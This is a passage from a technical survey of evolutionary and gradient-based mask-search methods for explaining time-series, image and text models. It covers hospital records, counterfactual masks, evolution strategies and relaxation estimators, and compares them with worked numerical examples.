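The strip lengths suit the data too. Where only five time steps mattered, no strip was longer than five. Someone explaining a real model wouldn't have that knowledge to guide the settings. But Lu and colleagues mention that adding more strips barely raised the fitness on the first dataset, so a researcher could instead add strips until the fitness levels off, running one search per setting. This is close to how Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi find the smallest sufficient area of a photograph, and it would be a fairer basis for the comparison with Dynamask.

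### Hospital records and human readers

On the MIMIC-III hospital records, the model predicts death within the next 48 hours. Lu and colleagues used 35 strips, each two to six hours long, to cover 149 values, or 10% of the input. They used the same share for every other method. They measured $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to its originally predicted class after the record is edited. CGS-Mask averaged 0.084, Dynamask 0.072, Integrated Gradients 0.051 and RISE 0.033.

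CGS-Mask's search maximises nearly the same quantity the test measures, so its lead over methods that never optimise it means little. The comparison with Dynamask is fairer, because Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained their hospital masks to maximise cross-entropy. But the difference is small in practice. If the logarithm is natural, 0.084 corresponds to a typical $p$ of about 92% and 0.072 to about 93%. Replacing the tenth of the record that either method selects doesn't change the typical prediction much.

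The extra components also matter less here than on artificial data. Without strips, translation or the grid, CGS-Mask still scored between 0.080 and 0.082, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004. Sun and colleagues had reported 0.088 for the simpler ES-Mask and the same 0.072 for Dynamask.

There is clearer evidence that the search itself makes progress. In the hospital experiment, the best fitness rose from 0.003 at the start to 0.097 after 50 generations and 0.125 after 90, then did not change in the last ten. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of convergence, but a population can also stop improving at a mask that is better than similar masks without being the best overall. Speed is not an obstacle, since a search took 5.3 seconds per patient, compared with the 3.6 seconds that Crabbé and van der Schaar report for Dynamask on different hardware.

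Lu and colleagues also showed masks from six methods to 254 members of the public aged 5 to 83 and asked them to rank the methods by how well they could tell important regions from unimportant ones. CGS-Mask came first for 168 of them (66%), and Dynamask had the second-best average rank. Among 54 further participants with medical backgrounds, 43% preferred CGS-Mask, a smaller share but still more than for any other method.

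In a second task, people had to find the variable with the highest total importance in a small table. With a yes-or-no mask, they took 6.3 seconds and were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 19.2 seconds and 40.6% with numerical masks. This is unsurprising, since counting ones is easier than adding decimals. Both tasks measure how readable a mask is, so an inaccurate mask made of neat strips would presumably have done just as well.

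Like the smooth methods, CGS-Mask replaces values and never removes a measurement. Its strips help a little when preprocessing carries laboratory results forward, because one strip can cover several hours of the same repeated blood test result.

The genetic algorithm doesn't require this, and a researcher could instead use an edit that deletes the marked measurements. Strips would then be an awkward unit, because at a density of 10.3%, a six-hour strip would contain 0.6 measurements on average, and if the measurements were scattered at random, about half of all such strips would remove nothing. One yes-or-no entry for each recorded measurement would make more sense on sparse data, but that means returning to the full list of 252 decisions.

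### Masks that change the predicted class

A large $\Delta$ doesn't have to mean a different decision. Other researchers evolve masks for counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change that moves the input into another class. Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, build on their earlier method Sub-SpaCE, which handles series with a single variable. Both methods take replacement values from the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the most similar known series that belongs to a different class. If $x^*$ is that neighbour, the edit is

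$$x' = m\cdot x^* + (1-m)\cdot x$$

For an abnormal electrocardiogram, $x^*$ could be the most similar normal one, and the mask specifies which stretches to copy from it. A mask of all ones turns the input into $x^*$, which changes the class as long as the model classifies $x^*$ correctly. The search only has to find a smaller mask that also changes the class.

Unlike CGS-Mask, Sub-SpaCE penalizes the size of the edit in its fitness function. The function combines several goals with fixed weights, so someone has to decide how to weigh a smaller edit against a more confident change of class. Multi-SpaCE avoids that decision by keeping the goals separate. It searches for edits that stay close to the original, alter few values, fall into few continuous stretches and look plausible, and it returns a range of edits that balance these goals differently.

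To compare masks without weights, the program asks whether one *dominates* another, meaning that it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The masks that no other mask dominates form the *Pareto front*. For the hospital patient with fever, fast pulse and old age, with a low score and few replaced features as the two goals, the front has four masks:

| Features replaced | How many | Score |
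|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9 |
| age | 1 | 0.7 |
| fever, pulse | 2 | 0.3 |
| all | 3 | 0.1 |

The front includes the mask that replaces only age, which no setting of the penalty $\lambda$ could yield. The mask that replaces only fever is not on the front, because replacing age is just as small an edit and lowers the score further.

Multi-SpaCE finds its front with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm for optimizing several goals at once. NSGA-II gives the first rank to all masks that no other mask dominates, sets them aside, gives the second rank to those that no remaining mask dominates, and so on. Within a rank, it favours masks with few others nearby, which spreads the population along the front. In a preliminary test on electrocardiograms, every edited recording changed class, usually with edits in three to five places. The perfect success rate is less impressive than it sounds,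 because copying enough of the neighbour changes the class.

These masks also give a narrower explanation than a deletion mask does. They show what would turn this recording into one like $x^*$, and a different neighbour could give a different explanation. A value that the recording and $x^*$ share can never appear in the explanation, even if the model relies on it heavily. The method also doesn't simulate missing measurements, because $x^*$ supplies a number for every time step.

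Several groups have adopted the idea of pursuing many goals at once. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, argue that existing methods tend to favour accuracy, closeness or sparsity and rarely achieve all three. *TX-Gen* (2024) also uses NSGA-II and guides the search with reference series to keep its results plausible. *EvoMorph* (2026) uses no mask. It explains models that estimate a number from the pulse wave recorded by an optical sensor, and evolves the waveform itself with edits designed for that kind of signal. This allows changes that no mask over fixed replacement values could produce, but someone must decide in advance which changes are physiologically reasonable. Evolution is only one of many approaches, and the survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026)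 lists Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE as evolutionary alongside methods that adapt similar examples or search a compressed representation of the series.

### Evolved masks for images

*MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) uses NSGA-II for the preservation objective on medical photographs. It divides each picture into about 100 segments and blacks out the ones that a mask drops. The two goals are to preserve the model's confidence in its original prediction and to keep as few segments as possible. A population of 50 masks evolves for 50 generations, which takes 2,500 queries. The paper gives LIME the same number of queries and keeps its five highest-ranked segments.

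They ran both methods on 50 photographs of blood cells and 50 of skin lesions. For one skin cancer, the model's confidence was 0.99 on the full picture and almost zero on LIME's five segments. MOXIE offered several alternatives:

| Explanation | Segments kept | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | about 5% | 0.992 |
| MOXIE, small | 15% | 0.969 |
| MOXIE, medium | 22% | 0.789 |
| MOXIE, large | 36% | 0.299 |

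The larger masks drop some segments that the smaller ones kept. A method that ranks segments once and shows the top of the list can't produce such masks, because its larger masks always contain its smaller ones.

Chowdhury and Dubey compare whole fronts by their *hypervolume*, the share of all combinations of size and confidence loss that at least one mask matches or beats. The three MOXIE masks in the table have a hypervolume of 0.48, and LIME's mask has 0.008. MOXIE's hypervolume was higher than LIME's on all 100 photographs. On blood cells, MOXIE averaged between 0.51 and 0.68, depending on how the pictures were segmented, while LIME averaged between 0.11 and 0.12.

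This comparison favours MOXIE because it sets a whole collection of MOXIE's masks against a single LIME mask. LIME ranks every segment, so keeping its top 5, 10, 20 and 40 would have given it a front as well. A stricter test is whether MOXIE found a mask that dominates LIME's. It did in 94% to 97% of cases on skin lesions, but in only 27% to 39% on blood cells. One possible reason is that MOXIE's random initial masks keep about 30 of the 100 segments, and 50 generations may be too few to reduce that to five.

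Another problem affects the skin lesion results. The model classified 38 of the 50 pictures as ordinary moles, and it stayed almost fully confident about these when only about 1% of the picture was visible. This is probably because it classifies a nearly black picture as a mole, which is the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found with black squares. Chowdhury and Dubey repeated the analysis on the other 12 pictures, and MOXIE still did better on every one, with 0.74 to 0.79 against 0.26 to 0.50.

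The same bias makes the skin cancer example harder to interpret. The larger masks include ordinary skin and parts of the picture's edge, and Chowdhury and Dubey conclude that the model is sensitive to regions outside the lesion. They may be right, but each segment that a mask restores also removes a black patch, which could be why the confidence rose. Repeating the search with blur instead of black would help distinguish the two explanations.

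MOXIE also illustrates that an evolutionary search optimizes the stated objective, even when it differs from the intended one. Two of the four ways of dividing the pictures produce segments of very unequal size, and these gave the most compact explanations when measured by the number of segments kept. But in the examples that Chowdhury and Dubey show, the masks kept fewer, larger segments and left more of the picture visible. Counting pixels instead of segments would prevent this.

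### Evolution and ordered search in text

Text methods often use a simple ordered search. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) looks for the words in a prompt that cause a language model to produce output such as toxic text. It replaces words with underscores and records how much each replacement lowers a toxicity score. If no single replacement brings the score below a threshold, it tries groups of words, starting with small groups whose members had the largest individual effects. This works well when the effects add up. But when two words are redundant, replacing only one has little effect, so the search gives the pair no priority over other pairs of apparently harmless words.

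*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose both which words of a document to replace and what to replace them with. Unusually, the goal is to change the explanation of a prediction with as few replacements as possible. The standard greedy search goes through words in order of importance and may replace more of them than necessary, which would make an explanation look more stable than it is.

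All these searches start again from random masks, or from a new ranking, for every input. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) combines genetic search with a neural network that reads a text and produces a yes-or-no mask for its words. The network can then produce a mask for a new text without another search.

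## Evolving a network that produces the mask

A genetic algorithm that searches over masks has to make a decision for each part of the input, and it has to start again for each new input. Neuroevolution can avoid both problems by evolving the weights of a network that takes an input and outputs a mask. The fitness of the weights is the score of that mask. If the network applies the same rule to every measurement, it needs no more weights for a hospital record with 2,000 measurements than for one with 252.

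The rule can be very small. For Kidger and colleagues' sepsis records, which have 34 variables, a network could score each measurement by adding a number specific to its variable, the measured value times one weight, the hour times another weight, and a constant. It would then remove the measurement if the score is above zero. This network has 37 parameters, however long the record is, but it can produce only some masks. For example, it could remove every late pulse reading, but if three pulse readings have the same value, it can't remove the first and third while keeping the second.

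*Indirect encoding* means generating something large from a few numbers. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) explains that this shrinks the search space but limits the search to a small part of the full set of solutions. One of the paper's examples is a method that stores a network's weights as a few frequency coefficients, much as JPEG stores a picture.

### The evolution-strategy update

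Backpropagation can't train the masking network if the edit removes measurements, because no gradient passes from the model's output back to the mask. An *evolution strategy* needs only a fitness score for each candidate set of weights. It draws the candidates from a distribution and moves that distribution towards those that score well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version to train networks that play video games and control simulated robots.

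Take a network with a single weight $\theta$ and fitness $F(\theta)$. The method adds noise $s\,e$ to the weight, where $s$ sets the size of the noise and $e$ comes from a standard normal distribution. It then tries to raise the average fitness of the noisy copies:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta + s\,e)] = \int F(u)\,p_\theta(u)\,du, \qquad p_\theta(u) \propto e^{-(u-\theta)^2/2s^2}$$

Here $u$ is the weight after adding the noise. In the integral, $\theta$ appears only in the bell curve $p_\theta$, so $F$ needs no derivative. The derivative of the bell curve with respect to $\theta$ is $p_\theta(u)\,(u-\theta)/s^2$. Since $u - \theta = s\,e$, this gives

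$$J'(\theta) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\,[F(\theta + s\,e)\,e] \approx g = \frac{1}{ns}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + s\,e_i)\,e_i$$

The program evaluates $n$ noisy copies, computes $g$ and replaces $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. When the network has thousands of weights, $\theta$, $e_i$ and $g$ are lists of numbers, and the program uses the same $n$ fitness values for every weight. GEEX and the likelihood-ratio method also use this formula, but they add the noise to the input being explained.

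Suppose $s = 0.5$ and the program draws $e = +1$ and $e = -1$, with fitness values of 0.4 and 0.1. Then

$$g = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.5}\,\big(0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1)\big) = 0.3$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.03, towards the better candidate. Salimans and colleagues always evaluate such mirrored pairs, which makes the estimate less noisy. For example, adding 10 to both fitness values would leave $g$ at 0.3 but would raise an estimate based only on the first draw from 0.8 to 20.8.

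They also replace the fitness values with their ranks. If four candidates score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9, the last counts four times as much as the first instead of ninety times. This keeps one lucky candidate from dominating the update. Salimans and colleagues found that it made the search less likely to settle early on a poor solution.

### Jumps in the fitness

Now suppose that the mask changes at a single point. Below $\theta = 0.2$ the network keeps a measurement and the fitness is 0, and above it the network removes the measurement and the fitness is 1. At $\theta = 0$ the ordinary derivative is zero, so gradient descent has nothing to follow. The average over the noise is

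$$J(\theta) = P(\theta + s\,e > 0.2) = \Phi\Big(\frac{\theta - 0.2}{s}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a smooth S-shaped curve. With $s = 0.5$ and $\varphi$ for the normal density, its slope at $\theta = 0$ is $\varphi(0.4)/0.5 \approx 0.74$, so the update pushes the weight towards the step.

A single mirrored pair gives only a very rough estimate of that slope. With $e = \pm 0.3$, the weights are 0.15 and −0.15, both below the step, so $g = 0$. With $e = \pm 1$, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and $g = 1$. About 31% of pairs return zero, and the average over all pairs is 0.74.

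The noise must sometimes carry a candidate across the step. If the step were at 2 instead of 0.2, only about 1 candidate in 32,000 would cross it, and the slope would be 0.0003. More noise would help, but it can also change which weights have the highest average fitness. For example, fitness might be 1 on a strip of weights only 0.1 wide, 0.6 on a distant strip 2 wide, and 0 everywhere else. With $s = 0.5$, the average fitness is 0.08 at the centre of the narrow strip and 0.57 at the centre of the wide one, so an evolution strategy would select the worse solution because noise reduces its fitness less.

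Jumps in a network's output can even be useful. For simulated hopping and swimming robots, Salimans and colleagues divided each movement command into ten levels, because the smooth commands sometimes changed too little when they added noise to the weights. On some video games, many of their noisy networks took the same action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this by normalising the networks' internal signals, which made the networks more sensitive to small differences between images. A masking network could have the same problem. If every noisy copy keeps every measurement, all the copies have the same fitness and the mirrored pairs cancel out.

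Li and colleagues' network for hotel reviews also handled a discontinuous edit, but its randomness was in the choice of words to drop. Salimans and colleagues compare random actions with random weights for games. With random actions, the variance of the gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions, whereas with random weights it doesn't depend on that number. The same reasoning should favour random weights for a mask that requires 252 decisions. But it assumes that no single decision has much influence on the result, which would be wrong for a model that relies heavily on one blood test.

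### The number of weights and the number of queries

A network with more weights usually needs more candidates, since each fitness value has to provide information about all the weights. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of steps grows linearly with the number of weights for general non-smooth problems. They add that the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of weights. Giving a linear model every feature twice doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder, and an evolution strategy behaves identically once the noise and the learning rate are halved. In their experiments, larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

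"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" compares an evolution strategy with A3C, a gradient-based way of learning from rewards, on 51 Atari games. With about the same amount of network computation, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It used a billion frames per game, compared with A3C's 320 million, but skipping backpropagation saved about two thirds of the computation per game played. An explanation method that pays for every query to a closed service wouldn't benefit from that saving, because the service charges for the forward pass.

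Evolution strategies are easy to spread over many computers. Each machine evaluates its own noisy copy of the network and sends the others only the score, because they can all recreate the noise from shared random seeds. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18. Running the search in parallel would shorten the wait for a researcher working with a closed model, but it would not reduce the number of queries.

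### Agents that see ten patches

Tang and colleagues evolved networks that select which parts of a picture to use. Their agents play two games, a car race seen from above and a version of the shooter *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs. The program shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. The agent selects ten of these patches, from about $4 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets of ten.

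It chooses by a kind of vote. Let $X$ be a table with one row of 147 colour values per patch. Two small tables of weights, $W_k$ and $W_q$, reduce each row to four numbers, and the agent computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{147}}\Big)$$

The softmax makes each row of $A$ add up to 1, so each patch has one vote, split among all the patches, and the sum of column $j$ is the total vote for patch $j$. With three patches and the rows (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the totals are 0.6, 2.1 and 0.3. If the agent may keep only one patch, it keeps the second.

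The agent passes only the positions of the ten patches with the most votes to a small recurrent network, which steers. A slight change in the votes usually leaves all ten positions unchanged, but occasionally one patch replaces another and a position jumps. No useful gradient can pass through this selection, so Tang and colleagues used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which directions to vary the weights in. In each generation it tried 256 sets of weights and scored each by its average result over 16 races or 5 rounds of *Doom*.

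CMA-ES tracks how every pair of weights varies together, so it rarely works for large networks. Tang and colleagues' agent has only 3,667 weights, or about 6.7 million pairs. A rival agent uses a world model, a network that learns to compress and predict what happens in the game. That agent has 4.7 million weights, or about 11 trillion pairs.

The attention table $A$ has 279,841 entries, but 1,184 weights are enough to generate it. If the frames were twice as wide and twice as high, there would be 2,209 patches and nearly 4.9 million entries, but the agent would still have 3,667 weights. Indirect encoding is meant to keep the number of evolved parameters small in this way. A mask for a single frame needs only 529 yes-or-no decisions, which is fewer than the agent's weights, but evolving the network is worthwhile because the same weights choose patches in every frame, and a race can last 1,000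 frames.

The same comparison applies to hospital records. For one patient with 252 measurements, evolving the mask directly could easily mean searching fewer numbers than evolving a network. Masking all 40,335 stays in Kidger and colleagues' data means deciding on about 10 million measurements, which one shared network could do. But its fitness would be an average over patients, so it might miss a reading that matters for only one of them.

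Tang and colleagues' agent scored 914 in the car race, where 900 counts as solving the task, and 1,125 in *Doom*, where the threshold is 750. They then changed the appearance of the race without retraining any agent:

| Version of the race | Tang and colleagues' agent | World model | Evolved without patch selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| different colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
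| black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| red blob on the grass | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |

PPO is a gradient-based method that learns from rewards. The third column of scores comes from a network with millions of weights, evolved by a genetic algorithm. That network did badly with different colours, so evolution alone doesn't explain the robustness. The restriction to a few patches more likely explains it. Tang and colleagues chose changes that didn't affect the important objects, and they acknowledge that this suits their method.

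Viewers can see which patches the agent picks, and most make sense. In the race they lie along the edge of the road and move to the bends before the car turns. In *Doom* they cover the fireballs, but also a portrait in the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect the agent uses the portrait as a fixed point for judging distances.

Such a picture doesn't show everything the agent uses. All 529 patches help determine which ten are selected, so a patch outside the top ten can still affect the steering. The highlighted patches can also be misleading. When Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random noise, the agent trained on normal races failed, scoring −58. Agents trained on the noisy version reached 577, but all ten of their patches lay on the noise. They apparently learned to steer away from it. Someone looking at the highlighted patches would see where the agent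 looked but could easily miss that it was using the noise to find the road.

Tang and colleagues built the input selection into the agent and evolved both together, so the agent has no earlier behaviour for the mask to explain. Explaining an existing model requires keeping that model fixed and using a different fitness function, which rewards masks for how they change the model's output.

### Smooth edits in continuous time

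In Contimask, Moebus and colleagues use neuroevolution to obtain a network that produces the mask. They describe their study as the first evaluation of saliency methods on models for irregular time series. They begin by translating methods for regular series into continuous time and show when these methods still apply.

The translation is necessary because many existing edits depend on how the data are spaced. Crabbé and van der Schaar call an edit *dynamic* if it builds the replacement from the same variable's values at neighbouring times. On an hourly grid, the two readings before and the two after always span four hours, but in an irregular record they might span ten minutes or three days.

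Suppose a patient's pulse was 80 at hour 1, 82 at hour 2, 120 at hour 3, 84 at hour 15 and 80 at hour 27. Averaging the middle reading with two readings on either side gives 89.2, but that average combines measurements from more than a day. An average over all readings within two hours gives 94, from the first three. In continuous time, the window has to be a length of time and not a number of readings:

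$$\mu(t) = \frac{\sum_j K\big(\tfrac{t-t_j}{h}\big)\,x_j}{\sum_j K\big(\tfrac{t-t_j}{h}\big)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the reading at time $t_j$, $h$ is the width of the window, and $K$ gives nearby readings more weight than distant ones. The edit still blends $x_j$ with $\mu(t_j)$, so it is differentiable in the mask.

This edit also works poorly on sparse data, because a reading with no neighbours within the window is its own local average and stays unchanged. If the values in Kidger and colleagues' sparse records were scattered at random, about 65% of readings would have no other reading of the same variable within two hours. A wider window would include more neighbours, but it would also mix in readings from when the patient's condition was different.

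A fixed replacement, such as the average over all patients, avoids this difficulty. The output of many models for irregular data changes smoothly with the measured values, so a researcher with access to the weights can train a mask with gradients. This approach is probably adequate when values are missing by chance, but not when missingness is informative.

### Searching with a removal edit

Contimask uses neuroevolution when the edit removes observations. The following made-up example, much simpler than any real application, shows how an evolution strategy can work with removal.

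A patient has had six blood tests, at hours 2, 9, 14, 20, 21 and 22 of a day, all with average results. The model's risk depends on the number $k$ of tests in the last six hours:

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(-3 + 1.2\,k), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

With $k = 3$, the risk is 0.65. The masking rule has a single weight, a cut-off time $c$, and removes every test after $c$. The fitness is the fall in risk minus 0.05 for each test removed:

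| Cut-off $c$ | Tests removed | Risk | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 22 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 21 to 22 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 20 to 21 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 14 to 20 | 3 | 0.05 | **0.45** |
| 9 to 14 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 to 9 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| before 2 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The cut-off starts at $c = 21.5$, where a small change still removes the same single test, so the derivative is zero. An evolution strategy with $s = 1$ and $e = \pm 1$ tries cut-offs of 22.5 and 20.5, with fitness values of 0 and 0.40. The update is $g = (0 - 0.40)/2 = -0.20$, and a learning rate of 5 moves the cut-off to about 20.5. The next pair, 21.5 and 19.5, gives $g \approx -0.10$ and moves the cut-off to just below 20. After these four trial queries, the rule removes the three tests that the model relied on.

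The search went well because a single cut-off happens to separate the tests that matter from those that don't. If the model had counted the tests at hours 2 and 22, the rule could not have removed both without removing all six. A network with more weights could produce more masks, but the search would be harder.

### Bias in a sepsis model

On the sepsis task, where 90% of the data is missing, Moebus and colleagues report that Contimask detected how structural differences in the data can bias the models. This kind of bias could harm patients. In the earlier blood-test example, a hospital that tests half as often would have two results instead of four for the same patient, and the model would put the risk at 0.23 instead of 0.65.

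Kidger and colleagues had to train each sepsis model twice, with and without the observation pattern, to measure how much the pattern helped. Removing observations tests a model that is already trained, and can show which measurements in a record affect its prediction. A hospital that has bought a finished system would need this kind of test because it can't retrain the system.

Nobody knows the correct mask for a real sepsis record, so the network's mask can't be scored against a known answer, as Dynamask's was on artificial data. If the search finds a set of measurements whose removal changes the prediction, a researcher can confirm the dependence by repeating the removal with one query, regardless of how the search found the set. But a search that finds no such set doesn't rule out a dependence, because it may have missed the right one.

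One more query, which replaces the same values instead of removing them, shows whether the effect comes from the pattern, as in the blood-test example. If it does, staff may have taken the measurements because they already suspected sepsis. Checking this requires knowing when doctors first suspected an infection or began treatment, because the model's outputs don't show why anyone ordered a test.

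## Is evolutionary search needed?

One query can confirm a dependence no matter how the search found it, so an evolutionary search is worth running only if it finds sets of measurements that are missed by methods that need less computation. One such method makes the removal gradual so that gradients can guide it. Another is a simpler search that, like evolutionary search, needs only scores.

### Making removal gradual

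Someone who has the weights of a model such as GRU-D can set a measurement's indicator to a value such as 0.7, instead of 0 or 1, and differentiate the model's output with respect to it. Replacing a yes-or-no choice with a continuous one in this way is called a *relaxation*.

In the earlier blood-test example, removing one of four tests lowers the risk from 0.65 to 0.43. Suppose a trained network gives the same two figures but has never received a fractional indicator, and happens to respond to an indicator $m$ with

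$$r(m) = 0.43 + 0.22\,m + m(1-m)$$

At $m=0.5$, the risk is then 0.79, higher than for either real record. The slope at $m=1$ is −0.78, which suggests that removing the test would raise the risk, so gradient descent leaves the indicator at 1.

Three standard estimators are meant to avoid this problem. They keep the test in the record with probability $p$ and adjust $p$ instead of $m$. The expected risk is $0.65\,p + 0.43\,(1-p)$, so its true slope is 0.22 for every $p$, and lowering $p$ lowers the expected risk.

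The *straight-through estimator* comes from Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. It draws $m$ as 0 or 1, runs the model on that real record, and then computes the gradient as though $m$ and $p$ were the same number:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p} \approx \frac{\partial r}{\partial m}\bigg|_{m \in \{0,1\}}$$

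The straight-through estimator is biased. In the example, the estimate is −0.78 when the test is kept and 1.22 when it is removed. At $p=0.5$ these average 0.22, which is correct, but at $p=0.9$ they average −0.58, which has the wrong sign. More samples don't help, because the average itself is wrong. This bias can matter in practice. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), accuracy stayed below about 93% with the simplest straight-through rule in the hidden layer and passed 98% with a different estimator there. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some papers use the name "straight-through" for setting a derivative to 1, while others use it for an estimator with a probabilistic justification.

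Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, use a random but smooth substitute for the draw. For a choice among $k$ options with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, it is

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. With two options, keep and remove, this becomes

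$$m = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + g_{\text{keep}} - g_{\text{remove}}\Big)\right)$$

If $p=0.5$ and the two noise terms differ by 0.5, then $m$ is 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.993 at a temperature of 0.1.

At a high temperature, the model mostly receives fractional indicators. In the blood-test example, a temperature of 1 and a starting probability of 0.9 push $p$ the wrong way, just as the straight-through estimator does. At a low temperature, the indicators are nearly 0 or 1, but the gradient is noisy because most draws have almost no slope and a few have a very steep one. Jang, Gu and Poole start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a version that gives the model an exact 0 or 1 and uses the smooth value only for the gradient.

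The *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE, needs no derivative of the model at all. Write $p = \sigma(a)$, so that the search can adjust $a$ freely. Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial a} = \mathbb{E}\big[(m-p)\,r(m)\big]$$

so averaging $(m-p)\,r(m)$ over real records gives the correct slope. Its weakness is variance. At $p=0.9$, a draw contributes 0.065 if the test stays and −0.387 if it goes. The average is 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.136, so it takes about 190 queries to bring the standard error down to half the slope. Subtracting a constant such as 0.6 from every risk leaves the average unchanged and reduces this to about 20 queries. With 252 measurements, however, the random removal of all the others adds noise to the estimate for each one.

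Jang, Gu and Poole compared these estimators on networks with yes-or-no units, using pictures of handwritten digits. The figures are losses, so lower is better:

| Estimator | Completing half a digit | Modelling whole digits |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 72.0 | 112.2 |
| Straight-through | 58.9 | 116.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 58.5 | 105.0 |
| Gumbel-softmax with real 0s and 1s | 59.3 | 111.5 |

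Gumbel-softmax did best on both tasks, but these networks trained with the fractional values from the start and could learn to handle them. An explanation has to use the model without retraining it, and a model trained only on complete measurements has had no chance to learn to handle fractional values.

### Records that cannot be half edited

Some removals change more than an indicator. In Che and colleagues' example, removing the reading of 40 at time 1.6 lengthens the interval that GRU-D receives at time 2.2 from 0.6 to 2.1. A program can also blend the two intervals, which gives 1.35 when the reading is half removed. That would put the last measurement at time 0.85, when nobody measured anything, and its value would be 44.5, halfway between the readings of 40 and 49. The gradient exists, but it measures how the model's output changes across records that no hospital could produce.

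Deleting a word moves every later word up one position, and this shift can't be made gradually. A language model's attention mask can gradually weaken a word's influence, but it leaves the later words in place, so even masking a word completely is different from deleting it.

Relaxation also needs a gradient, so it can't be used on tree ensembles or closed services. *BOND* (2025) estimates derivatives across a black-box component by perturbing its inputs, but it relies on standard assumptions such as smoothness to perform well.

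The score-function estimator works in all of these cases because it runs the model only on real edited records. Li and colleagues used it to train their word-dropping network from rewards. An evolution strategy applies the same principle to noise in a network's weights. A non-differentiable edit therefore doesn't by itself require evolutionary search.

Gradient and removal methods can also be more similar than their names suggest. For networks that process graphs, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that perturbation methods become gradient methods under certain assumptions. It also examines a method that ranks connections by a "linear gradient", a score that normally amounts to the change from deleting one connection at a time.

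### Equal budgets on text

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested whether directed search is worth using, with six text classification datasets and two measures. *Sufficiency* is the fall in the model's confidence when it receives only the selected words, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when those words are missing, so higher is better. Each search could run the model up to 1,000 times for each explanation size.

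Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues compared it with four searches of their own:

- Gradient search adjusts a number for each word, using Gumbel-softmax.
- Taylor search uses the gradient to predict which change to the current set would help most.
- Ordered search takes word scores from LIME and tries sets in order of their total score.
- Parallel local search starts from several random sets, proposes a small change to each, and accepts a change only if the score improves.

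They also included LIME, Integrated Gradients and Anchors, an established method that explains a prediction with a short rule.

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its lead over the second-best method reached 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. Gradient search, which uses relaxation, did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons. However, the budget allowed fewer than 500 gradient updates, and a longer run might have done better.

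The budgets were less equal than they look, because one set of LIME scores ranks the words for every size of explanation, while a search has to start again for each size. When the searches had only 250 runs per size, LIME won 8 of 24 comparisons. Someone who wants explanations of several sizes and pays for each query might reasonably choose LIME.

Hase and colleagues did not test a genetic algorithm. Their local search resembles one with mutation but no crossover, so the results support directed search in general but do not show whether recombining masks helps.

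### What crossover could add

The 40-sentence treaty document is a rough example. The score drops only when a mask removes both date sentences or both place sentences. The search has to find all four sentences using masks that remove exactly four.

| Method | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Random search | 91,390 |
| Local search that has already found one pair | 1,440 |
| Crossover of two masks that have found one pair each | 70 |

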